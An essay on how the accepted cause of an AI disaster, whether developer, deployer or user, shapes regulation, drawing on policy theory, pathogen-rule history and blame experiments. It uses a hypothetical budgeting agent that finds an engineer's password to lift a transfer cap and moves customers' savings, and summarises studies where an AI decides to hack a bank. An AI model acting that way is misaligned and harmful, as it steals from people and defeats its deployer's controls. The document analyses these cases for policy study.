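# Who gets blamed for an AI disaster: the model's developer, the deployer or the user

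## How the accepted cause of a disaster shapes regulation

Harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually involves at least three parties. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it to work in a product or service, and the user gives it instructions. The developer and deployer may be the same company. When something goes badly wrong, victims, journalists, courts and politicians ask which party is to blame. The answer affects regulation, because legislators tend to write rules for whomever they hold responsible. They can restrict who may use AI if they blame users, how companies build it into products if they blame deployers, or which models anyone may train if they blame developers. These rules burden different people to very different degrees, so each party has a strong interest in how the public understands the event.

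The dispute is sharpest over frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. A model's capability is what it is able to do, whether or not anyone asks it to. If a model can find flaws in banking software, its developer may have created the means of a disaster long before any user wants to cause one.

### One theft, told three ways

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a frontier model and sells access to it. A budgeting company builds the model into an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as making payments rather than only answering questions. Customers connect their bank accounts so that the agent can pay bills and move savings, and one weekend the agent empties 40,000 accounts.

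Suppose a thief caused the disaster. He signed up under a stolen identity, told the agent to find a way into other customers' accounts, and sent the money abroad. This is misuse, which means harm that a user intends and AI helps to bring about. A legislator who hears this version asks how the thief got access to such a tool and proposes a rule on user access, such as identity checks, bans, or releasing the strongest models only to approved customers.

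In a version without the thief, an ordinary customer asks the agent to close her old accounts and put everything in the new one. The budgeting company had given the agent one master credential for all customers, with no transfer cap or confirmation step, and a faulty database lookup matched "old accounts" to those of 40,000 strangers. This is an integration failure, meaning harm caused by how a deployer built AI into a product, such as through excessive permissions or missing checks. The obvious remedy is a deployment rule, perhaps one requiring a person to approve large transfers.

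Or suppose the company had set sensible limits. On Friday it asked the agent to clear a backlog of failed bill payments by Monday. The agent ran into the transfer cap, searched the company's systems until it found an engineer's password, lifted the cap, and used some customers' savings to pay other customers' bills. The agent was acting against instructions, meaning it took harmful steps nobody asked for while pursuing a task. Identity checks would not have stopped this, and the deployer had already set limits. Attention then turns to how the developer trained the model, and so to training rules, which range from duties to test a model for safety to a ban on training above a set size.

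The accepted cause of a disaster makes some rules much easier to argue for, but it doesn't determine which rule to adopt. Someone who blames a disaster entirely on thieves who misused a model can still want to regulate the developer, because thieves are numerous and hard to find while frontier developers are few and easy to find. American law on stolen credit cards works somewhat like this. The thief is to blame, but since 1970 a federal statute has capped the cardholder's loss at $50, which leaves most of the cost with businesses that can build fraud detection.

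### Why the facts leave the blame open

Real disasters usually combine these versions. In a combined case, a thief typed the request, the company had issued a master credential, and the model was able to find the password and did not refuse. Each of these is a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. So are the bank's thin weekend staffing, the payment network's instant transfers and the existence of online banking. Even an investigator with a complete log of the weekend could list all of these causes without establishing who is to blame.

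People narrow the long list of conditions behind an event to a short one by comparing what happened with an alternative they have in mind. They cite as the cause the condition that differs between the two. Hilton (1991) illustrates this with the American decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan. The two countries had to be at war for it to happen, but they would have been at war whether or not the United States used the bomb, so the war is a background condition and does not explain the choice.

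Much then depends on the alternative. If one asks why this budgeting company lost the money when a dozen competitors running the same model did not, the master credential stands out. Ask instead why it happened this year and not two years ago, when the company's security was just as poor, and the new model's capability stands out. Ask why this customer's session ended in theft when millions of others didn't, and the thief does. All three questions are fair and all three answers are true. (Experiments on blame suggest that people also lean towards some kinds of cause over others, whatever the comparison.)

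Courts also have to narrow the list, because they decide liability, the legal duty to answer for harm, which is distinct from moral or political blame. They do this mainly by looking for a proximate cause, a but-for cause that the law treats as close enough to the harm to carry liability. Whether a cause is close enough depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. In many American cases, a third party's deliberate crime frees an earlier careless party from liability, but usually not if that party should have seen the crime coming. The budgeting company would argue that it could not have predicted this thief, and its customers would reply that theft is a predictable risk where bank accounts are involved. A harm can have several proximate causes, and a court may divide the damages among the parties responsible.

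Judges have long argued about how far deciding what caused a harm differs from politics. In 1924, guards on the Long Island Railroad helped a man onto a moving train and knocked loose his parcel, which turned out to hold fireworks. The explosion brought a set of scales down on Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some way off on the platform. She sued, and New York's highest court ruled against her in 1928. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, wrote that courts stop tracing consequences at some point for reasons of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice. "This is not logic. It is practical politics." His description seems about right for a new kind of harm with no precedents, but it probably goes too far for everyday cases, where precedent constrains judges fairly tightly.

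The but-for test has another weakness that matters for AI. Suppose the thief had a rival developer's model open in another window and would have used it if the first had refused. Removing the first model would not have prevented the theft, so strictly it was not a but-for cause. Few people would excuse its developer for that reason, and courts have other tests for such cases. But a regulator has to take the second model into account, because a rule that binds only the first developer would not have prevented the theft. Who deserves the blame is a separate question from what would stop the next theft, though people often confuse the two in public debate after a disaster.

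### Stone's four kinds of causal story

The political scientist Deborah Stone gave the standard account of how politics handles this in a 1989 article, *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*. A causal story here is a public account of what caused a harm, including who is to blame and who should fix it. Stone sorts these stories into four types by whether someone guided the action and whether anyone intended the consequence. The three versions of the bank theft fit these types roughly as follows.

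| | Intended consequence | Unintended consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Guided action** | *Intentional cause.* Misuse: the thief meant to steal | *Inadvertent cause.* Integration failure: the deployer meant to build a useful product and was careless |
| **Unguided action** | *Mechanical cause.* The model as the thief's instrument, carrying out his will | *Accidental cause.* An agent acting against instructions, seen as a machine running amok |

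The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* classifies hurricanes as an accidental cause, and cigarette makers that kept selling after they had evidence of harm as an intentional one. It classifies the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, an American law meant to close achievement gaps between schoolchildren, as an inadvertent cause because teachers taught to the test, which displaced art, history and music.

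A mechanical cause can be a machine or a person who acts like one, such as an official who applies a policy to the letter. The chapter's example is the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. An employee sent the alert by mistake, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. The same episode could therefore be blamed on a person, which suggests retraining the employee, or on a machine, which suggests redesigning the software.

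For Stone, placing a harm in the table is a political act because the choice of cause has political effects. *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement, 2015) summarizes these effects. Causal stories assign blame, identify victims, give certain actors standing as "fixers" and create new alliances. The potential fixers have a stake in the diagnosis even though they did not cause the harm. If the bank theft is blamed on misuse, the police and firms that sell identity checks gain work and authority. If it is blamed on an integration failure, bank supervisors and auditors do. If the agent is thought to have acted against instructions, safety researchers and whichever agency gets to test models benefit.

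Stone observes that accusers regularly try to present a harm as closer to intentional, while the accused try to present it as an accident, for which nobody is responsible. The account of an agent acting against instructions is unusually open to such disputes because it can fit any of Stone's four categories. A developer can call the weekend's events a freak malfunction. A critic can answer that the developer trained the model carelessly, which is inadvertent cause, or that it rewarded the model for getting past obstacles, so the agent mechanically did what it was trained to do. If earlier tests had shown agents searching for passwords and the developer released the model anyway, the case starts to look like the cigarette makers'. Stone's scheme has no place for a machine with aims of its own. A person who thinks of the agent that way may want to call it the intentional wrongdoer, but that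 would leave open which human has to act.

Warnement quotes a later book in which Stone calls causal theories in politics "neither right nor wrong" and describes conflicts over them as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility." The second claim seems correct, but the first is too strong. If the logs show that no thief existed, the misuse story is false, and it will probably lose support once people know. Evidence can rule out some stories, but it often leaves several plausible ones, and the choice among those is political.

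### Waiting solutions and sudden events

Stone explains what people fight about, but John Kingdon, another political scientist, is more useful on timing. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes policymaking as separate streams of problems, policy proposals and politics. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his central idea as a policy window that opens now and then, giving people an often brief chance to join the streams.

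Proposals usually exist before the policy window opens. In passages reproduced on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, Kingdon describes communities of researchers, congressional staff and interest-group analysts who float ideas over lunch, in papers and in draft bills, often for years. He calls the slow process of getting others used to an idea "softening up". He also borrows the phrase "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer" from earlier writers on organisations. *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, a Global Family Research Project guide for people who evaluate advocacy, treats it as normal for advocates to develop a proposal, wait for the right problem to come along, and attach the proposal to it.

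A disaster can present the problem that advocates of a policy have been waiting for. Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for crises, symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. In 1997 Thomas Birkland narrowed it so that researchers could test it. In the definition that Warnement quotes, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm on a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. The bank theft would qualify if customers found their accounts empty on Monday morning. If the developer had discovered the problem privately and disclosed it four months later, the event would not meet the last condition, and the developer would have had that time to prepare its account of the cause.

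A disaster can also shape the response to later ones. Warnement reports Birkland's finding that the sweeping changes in American aviation security after 11 September 2001 drew on ideas already "on the shelf" from earlier cases, including the destruction of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and of TWA Flight 800 in 1996. Many officials at first suspected that a bomb had destroyed the TWA flight, and the government tightened airport security that year. Crash investigators concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank. A disaster that had nothing to do with terrorism thus helped prepare the response to a terrorist attack, because policy followed the cause people believed at the time and the correction came too late to matter much.

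Warnement, whose paper proposes a study of hurricanes and earthquakes, expects the two to produce different politics, partly because the solutions for earthquakes are technical and tend to stay within specialist communities. The political scientist Peter May called such cases "policies without publics". If the same holds for AI, rules on how models are trained start at a disadvantage, because far fewer voters can picture a test for whether a model will steal a password than can picture an identity check.

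*Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) describes the aftermath of a major emergency as a framing contest. Governments and their critics each interpret the causes and lessons of the crisis in ways meant to help them escape blame, strengthen their political position and defend the policies they already favour. The bank example left out the regulator who approved the budgeting company's licence. That regulator may also be at fault, and is likely to have a lot of influence over the official inquiry.

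### How blame for car crashes moved to the car

The accepted cause of American road deaths has changed, and the change is well documented. For decades the dominant view blamed crashes on bad driving, and the joke was that the most dangerous part of a car was "the nut behind the wheel". Governments and safety groups responded with driver education, traffic policing and better roads. These were mostly user rules. By the mid-1960s close to 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads.

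The rival account had existed for a long time. In the 1940s Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War, began studying why some people live through violent impacts. He and later researchers drew attention to the "second collision", in which the occupant strikes the inside of the car. Drivers might cause most crashes, but rigid steering columns and hard dashboards caused many of the deaths. This was compatible with the old view, but it shifted attention from why the car crashed to why the driver died, and therefore to a different but-for cause.

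Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought the argument to a mass audience with *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. Attention peaked the following March, when the president of General Motors apologised to Nader before a Senate subcommittee because the company had hired private detectives to investigate him. Road deaths had never been a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because they happened one or two at a time all over the country. The scandal served as the focusing event instead, though it revealed nothing about car design. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a vote against it in either chamber, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966. The act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. William Haddon, a physician who had long argued for treating road injury as a public health problem, became the first head of the new safety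 agency and so a fixer in Stone's sense.

So far, the case supports the view that changing the accepted cause changes the rules, but some details complicate it. On the same day, Johnson signed a companion law that pushed the states to run highway safety programmes, including driver education and licensing, so Congress began regulating manufacturers while still trying to change drivers' behaviour. The early vehicle standards drew on existing requirements for cars the government bought for itself, which were Kingdon's waiting solution. Later evidence also weakened Nader's most famous example, the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair. Federal safety officials reported in 1972 that the early Corvair was no more prone to loss of control than comparable cars. By then the standards were well established, and they were based on the evidence about the second collision rather than the Corvair's handling.

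### Whether the target comes first

Most of the people who spread the new account of car crashes already wanted to regulate car makers. This suggests a serious rival hypothesis, that political actors may choose the target first and the causal story afterwards. On this view, a senator who has wanted for years to restrain AI developers will blame the bank theft on a training failure, while a senator who wants to protect them will blame it on a criminal. Each would have given the same kind of explanation for almost any other disaster. The causal story would then justify the policy but explain very little about why it passed.

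Old proposals alone don't prove that the accepted cause of a disaster has no effect on regulation. A proposal can fail for twenty years and pass only when a convincing story about the cause makes it look like the solution. In that case the story helped the rule pass, even though the idea for the rule came earlier. It is also quite possible that advocates pick their targets in advance, while the undecided legislators whose votes they need are swayed by the account of the cause.

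The two hypotheses predict different things. If the accepted cause drives policy, the rule should fit the cause, and people should change their proposals when the disaster is of a different kind. If people choose the target first, they should propose the same rule after a theft by a criminal as after a malfunction, and some of the rules that pass should be ones that could not have prevented the event that prompted them. Cases in which investigators overturn the first account are especially useful, because a legislator who was following the evidence then has a reason to revise the rule, while one who had already settled on the target will keep the rule and look for another justification.

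## American biology after the 2001 anthrax letters and the 2014 laboratory accidents

Pathogen research offers a fairly direct test of the two hypotheses because the field had two shocks, each followed by a different kind of rule. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001, Congress restricted who may hold dangerous pathogens. After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the government stopped paying for certain experiments, no matter who wanted to do them. In AI terms, the restriction on holding pathogens is a user-access rule, while the funding halt is close to a training rule because it was meant to keep anyone from creating a dangerous capability.

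### The anthrax letters and the changing suspect

The letters were postmarked 18 September and 9 October 2001. Two went to media organisations in New York, two went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, and at least one more probably went to a publisher in Florida. At least 22 people contracted anthrax and five of them died, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010).

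The notes inside the anthrax letters bore the date of the September 11 attacks and ended with "Allah is great". Johnston and Broad (2001), in *A Qaida Connection Gains Currency in FBI Anthrax Probe*, reported that investigators suspected accomplices of the hijackers. President Bush and other senior officials publicly voiced the same suspicion, although one official quoted in HeraldNet's *Anthrax from within?* knew of no intelligence to support it. Others suspected Iraq. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Answers in Anthrax Probe Only Yield More Questions*, a domestic culprit would mean an ordinary criminal investigation, while Iraqi involvement could open a new front in the war.

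By 2007 the FBI had traced the spores in the letters to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, and the Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone. The FBI had earlier investigated Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory, but cleared him because he never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

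Outside reviewers were less sure about the science. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) accepted that the spores resembled those in the flask but found that investigators had not fully explored other explanations. It took no position on Ivins's guilt. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) found the genetic tests generally sound, but also found that the FBI's contractors had developed them without a common framework and that one had skipped a key check. Ivins never stood trial, so no court has tested the rest of the evidence. These doubts are mostly about whether Ivins did it and do little to revive the theory of a foreign plot, though the National Academies committee wanted a closer look at inconsistent traces of the same strain from an overseas site.

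### Rules on who may hold a pathogen

Congress had already passed a law on dangerous pathogens before the 2001 letters. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used fake letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria. No law prohibited him from acquiring them, and he ended up pleading guilty to wire fraud (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security*). A 1996 act then created a list of "select agents", and from 1997 laboratories had to register if they shipped or received one, but not if they only stored one. When the FBI asked in 2001 for a list of every laboratory holding anthrax, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, could supply only a partial one.

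The USA PATRIOT Act, which Bush signed on 26 October 2001, made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose that reasonably justified the type and quantity. It also barred several groups from possessing select agents at all:

- people under indictment for, or with a conviction for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- fugitives and users of illegal drugs
- people in the country illegally
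- people with a formal finding of mental incapacity or a committal to a mental institution
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the military
- nationals of countries that the government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents

A second act, in June 2002, closed the gap the FBI had run into by requiring laboratories to register possession and use as well as transfers. Laboratories also had to restrict access to people with a legitimate need and submit those people's names and fingerprints. The Attorney General's staff then checked whether each person fell into a barred category or was suspected of terrorism or spying. By the end of 2012 the government had registered more than 400 facilities and approved over 13,000 people.

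The bar on nationals of terrorism-sponsoring countries fits the theory of a foreign plot. Most of the other categories of barred people closely follow the federal list of those who may not own guns, and the Justice Department had put a version of the ban into a draft bill in September 2001, before doctors diagnosed the first anthrax case. The ban was what Kingdon would call a solution waiting for a problem, and September 11 had already prompted the department to propose it. Registration fits the letters better, because investigators had just discovered that they needed it and would have needed it whoever the culprit was.

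Neither measure would obviously have stopped Ivins, whose job involved working with anthrax. The Justice Department describes e-mails that show his mental health worsening before the attacks, but the mental health restriction applies only to people with a formal finding or committal, and he kept his access for years afterwards.

The rules changed along with the accepted culprit. The Army laboratory froze its select agent research in early 2009 for an inventory, which FAS's *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* connects to the scrutiny over Ivins. In 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to single out the most dangerous agents. Laboratories that hold these must now assess staff before and during their access and brief them every year on insider threats. Morse thinks the spores' apparent origin in a federal laboratory played an important part in the design of these changes. This is decent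 evidence that policy responds to the accepted cause, but the government added the insider rules to the earlier ones and kept the categories aimed at outsiders.

Both accounts also blamed a person who misused a pathogen. People could have blamed the biodefence programme that grew the spores, and the obvious remedy would then have been to do less of that research, but federal funding for it increased.

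Germany took a different course. It had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but no attack, and it kept relying on general biosafety laws that date back to 1900. Morse, drawing on Jonathan Tucker's work, attributes the difference to framing, with American officials seeing a security problem and German officials seeing one part of the wider problem of infectious disease. That may be right, but an attack that killed five people, as the American one did, would probably have changed the German view too.

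### What the access rules cost

Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the best-known estimate in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola, excluding types that the rules would not affect, such as review articles, and compared the counts with research funding recorded in two databases. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the select agent list. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010) gives the main results in papers per million dollars of American funding.

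| | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues estimated that efficiency fell two- to fivefold. That probably overstates the effect of the laws, since papers per dollar also fell for *Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium. If anthrax research had seen only the same proportional decline, it would have produced about 11 papers per million dollars after 2002, about 8 more than it did. Ebola research would have produced about 9, about 3 more than it did.

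Even these smaller losses were not caused by the rules alone. The researchers could not match grants to particular papers. Morse points out that they did not adjust for the kind of research or the cost of laboratory animals and high-containment work, and that universities were charging more of their staff's salaries to grants. Morse is not a neutral critic, having worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original framework, but the objections seem sound.

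The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly after the laws passed, because funding had grown so much. The work also spread to more institutions, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to concentrate in a few. New scientists entered the field, but many did not stay. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. Scientists the team interviewed described slower exchanges of samples and more paperwork. In a separate survey in 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had paid for required security upgrades out of research funds. In a later survey, 93% still thought the government should regulate these agents.

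The benefit of the rules is harder to measure than their burden. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, but none of theft. The rules may have prevented thefts, or thefts may have been very rare anyway.

### The 2014 accidents and the funding pause

The 2014 accidents caused no known infections. In June the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had passed on anthrax bacteria it wrongly believed were dead, possibly exposing dozens of staff. In July government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox, some sixty years old, in a storage room near Washington. The CDC then revealed that its influenza laboratory had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with the far deadlier H5N1 strain and shipped it to another laboratory. The Verge's *White house halts research into super strains of infectious diseases* (2014) traces that mistake to a researcher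 rushing to a meeting.

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government announced a pause on new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced abilities (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause covered projects reasonably expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. Tests on natural viruses could continue unless they were likely to have the same effect, and agency heads could exempt urgent work. Officials asked researchers who already had grants, or who used other money, to stop voluntarily. They cited "recent U.S. biosafety incidents" without naming any.

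The 2014 accidents came from failures to kill bacteria, keep samples apart and keep track of old stock, and none involved a virus that scientists had enhanced. The CDC responded by temporarily closing two laboratories and halting shipments from others. The pause on gain-of-function research came from a separate dispute, which began in 2011 when it emerged that two teams had made H5N1 transmissible through the air between ferrets. Akst notes in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that the teams' work had already prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research.

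In July 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other scientists, calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group, cited the anthrax, smallpox and bird flu incidents as a reason to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks. In September the government issued guidelines on research with possible military or terrorist uses, and experts criticised it for leaving out gain-of-function work, according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*. The funding pause followed within weeks, and Lipsitch calls it "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

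So the accidents seem to have prompted the government to act when it did, while its choice of target seems to have come from the older dispute. The mismatch between the accidents and the target supports the view that the target came first, but less strongly than it first appears. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so a mistake with it mainly endangers people nearby, whereas the same mistake with an enhanced influenza virus could start a pandemic. The accidents were evidence of how often good laboratories make mistakes, which matters most for the pathogens that would do the most harm. A rule aimed at those pathogens could therefore be a sensible response to the accidents even if it didn't address their cause.

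Officials planned to adopt a permanent policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted more than three. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, lifted it on 19 December 2017, when its parent department adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them. Francis Collins, then the NIH director, said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that exceptions had let ten of them continue. The other eleven stopped, waited or changed course. Nobody appears to have estimated the knowledge or vaccines lost to the delay. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (2018) describes the same gap for pathogen rules generally, with little if any quantitative data on indirect effects.

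### From a pause to a prohibition

The Covid-19 pandemic gave opponents of gain-of-function research a much larger event to cite. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and, as Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported, gave officials 120 days to put a stricter policy in place. The policy came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. By then the government had suspended 40 projects, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Under the new policy, the 40 projects were to stay suspended until agencies issued guidance and set up the review process.

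The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies to every biological agent, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. It bars federal money for work that has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment or the re-creation of an extinct pathogen, if serious harm to society could follow. An independent board must review borderline projects, and violators can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. Purely computational work remains eligible unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern, so a scientist may be able to get a federal grant to design an organism on a computer even if the policy bars funding to build it.

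Lipsitch, who had welcomed the 2014 pause, fears that the new policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the ban will hamper responses to future outbreaks.

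Scientists had not agreed that a laboratory caused the pandemic when Trump ordered the ban. Some people suspect an engineered virus, while others think the evidence points to transmission from animals. The administration had publicly endorsed the laboratory account a few weeks before the order, and its endorsement was enough because the order needed no vote in Congress. Here "accepted cause" means the cause accepted by the people in office, which an election can change without new evidence.

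### Limits of the comparison with AI

The government could pause these experiments in a day because it funded them. Even the 2026 policy applies to private research only indirectly, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping all such work would require new legislation. Frontier AI developers rely mainly on private money, so a comparable pause on training would require a statute, or at least the companies' consent.

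The access rules also applied to a small population. Checking the fingerprints of 13,000 laboratory staff is very different from checking everyone who uses a popular AI model. The rules still had a gap, because someone with microbiological training can isolate many select agents from nature. Models that anyone can download leave a similar gap in user-access rules, and downloading one takes much less skill.

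The two cases differed in more than their accepted causes. The letters killed five people within weeks of September 11, when Congress was ready to pass almost any measure against terrorism. The 2014 accidents hurt nobody, and the response needed only an executive decision about grants.

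## Experiments and a jury verdict on whom people blame

The anthrax letters and the laboratory accidents differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the difference in policy came from what people accepted as the cause. Experimenters can avoid this problem by writing a story, changing a fact about who did what, and giving each version to different people. The experiments so far measure blame but not which rules people would support, so they address only half of the argument, which is whether the facts of a disaster change people's minds about who is responsible.

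### Who decided to hack the bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants. In most versions of the story, an AI system with millions of users hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen them. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

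In the first study, 50 people read that a user named Henry Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI decided on its own to break into the bank. They rated the AI 80.4 for causality and 78.4 for blame, compared with 42.2 and 45 for Brown.

The second study had about 160 participants and three versions of the story. When Brown explicitly ordered the AI to infiltrate the bank, the result reversed, and participants rated Brown at 82 for causality and the AI at 62.2. When he set only the goal, they again rated the AI well above him. In the third version, he made no request but mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence. Participants rated the AI about the same as when Brown had set the goal, and they still gave Brown 49 for blame. That is high for someone who had only talked about his plans, and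 it may be partly because the story had no other human to blame.

Participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without Brown's order as without the AI. They apparently saw both as but-for causes, yet they gave Brown a blame rating of 87 and the AI 47. Carro and Lagnado think the difference comes from perceived autonomy. In an earlier experiment where both parties were human, people usually saw the one who carried out the act as the main cause, but an AI that follows an order probably looks more like a tool.

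The third study swapped the roles. When the AI ordered Brown to hack the bank and he obeyed, participants rated him 84 for causality and the AI 56, so they saw the human as the main cause whether he gave the order or followed it. When the AI told him only to generate money and he chose to hack the bank, he scored 93 and the AI 27. A human who gave the AI the same vague instruction had scored 51. People seem to expect more of a human than of a machine in the same position, but in both stories with the vague instruction they put most of the responsibility on whoever chose the crime.

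This suggests that the parties to a real disaster will argue most over who chose the harmful step. The developer would want to show that the user asked for it, and the user would want to show that the AI came up with it.

### Adding a developer to the story

The fourth study, again with about 160 people, introduced the company that developed the AI. In one version, Brown orders the hacking, and investigators discover that the developer's own tests had shown the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them. The developer had released the AI anyway to beat competitors. In the other version, Brown sets only the goal and goes grocery shopping while the AI works, and the developer has not done enough security testing. The average causality ratings from the second and fourth studies were as follows.

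| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | not in story |
| User sets only the goal | 51 | 80 | not in story |
| AI sets the goal itself | 48 | 78 | not in story |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored its tests | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| User sets only the goal, developer tested too little | 38 | 73 | 82 |

The developer scored high in both versions, even though it was the furthest from the theft. When a malicious user gave the order, participants rated the developer's blame at 78 and the user's at 88. They also thought the developer was better placed than the user to foresee the harm. People therefore seem to blame the developer even when a user clearly misuses the AI, at least if the developer knew about the danger.

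Carro and Lagnado report that the developer's presence lowered ratings of the user but not of the AI. When Brown, the user, set only the goal, his causality rating fell from 51 without the developer to 38 with the developer. However, the story without the developer also mentioned Brown's political campaign, which the developer story left out. In the first study, which also left out the campaign, his causality rating was 42. Compared with that study, his ratings fell by only about 4 points for causality and 9 for blame, so the developer's presence probably reduced blame on the user by less than the headline result implies.

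A bigger limitation is that the developer did something wrong in both versions, so the results cannot show whether people would blame a careful developer far less. After a real disaster, a developer that had followed every accepted testing standard would have a defence that Carro and Lagnado's fictional company lacked.

The fifth study divided the AI into a language model, which turned Brown's request into steps, and agent software, which took the credentials and moved the money. When Brown set only the goal, the software scored 78 for causality, the model 69 and Brown 25. When he ordered the hacking, he scored 89 and participants rated the two components about equally. A developer often supplies the model while a deployer builds the software around it, so the software's higher score in the first case might mean that people lean slightly towards blaming the deployer. That is speculative,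 because the story didn't specify which company made which part.

### Mock jurors and the AI's share of the fault

In Carro and Lagnado's studies, participants could give every party a high score. Courts often have to divide a fixed total, and they can't assign any of it to an AI system because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with the AI's share when they learn that it can't be assigned to the AI, in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

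They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories, all with a loss of $100,000:

- A fan posts cloned recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses one to convince the influencer's husband that she has been kidnapped.
- A man with kidney disease follows an AI diet plan, along with a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the author loses his book deal.
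- A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

In the first phase, the jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69, or 36%, gave the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors gave it some fault in nearly 40% of the judgements on the novel and the deleted records, where the company's product had contributed to the harm, and much less often in the other two stories. Listing the AI on the form as one of four parties may have encouraged people to give it a share, but most still gave it none.

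In the second phase, the researchers explained that the AI could not bear fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Three jurors had each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked novel to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another split it among the other three in proportion to their original shares. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the author's and the editor's.

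If the company ought to take on all of its AI's fault, blame "leaked" to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, or 73%. But that figure includes the juror who raised everyone's share in proportion and didn't really turn against anyone. Nguyen and colleagues also counted only the cases where the victim's or user's share rose more than proportionally, and found 26 out of 95, or 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame away from the company. It may still be a little high, because some jurors may simply have changed their minds, and no comparison group repeated the task with the AI left in. Leakage to the user resembles what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human takes the blame for a machine's failure.

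Nguyen and colleagues treat the developer and the deployer as one party, a company that both "developed and deployed" the AI, so their results can't show whether people would blame the developer or the deployer. They justify this by saying that two companies can settle by contract who pays. This is reasonable if the aim is to compensate the victim, but a legislator still has to decide whose conduct to regulate, and a small deployer may have little power to negotiate with a frontier developer. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases that involve automated decisions.

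### How fault turns into money

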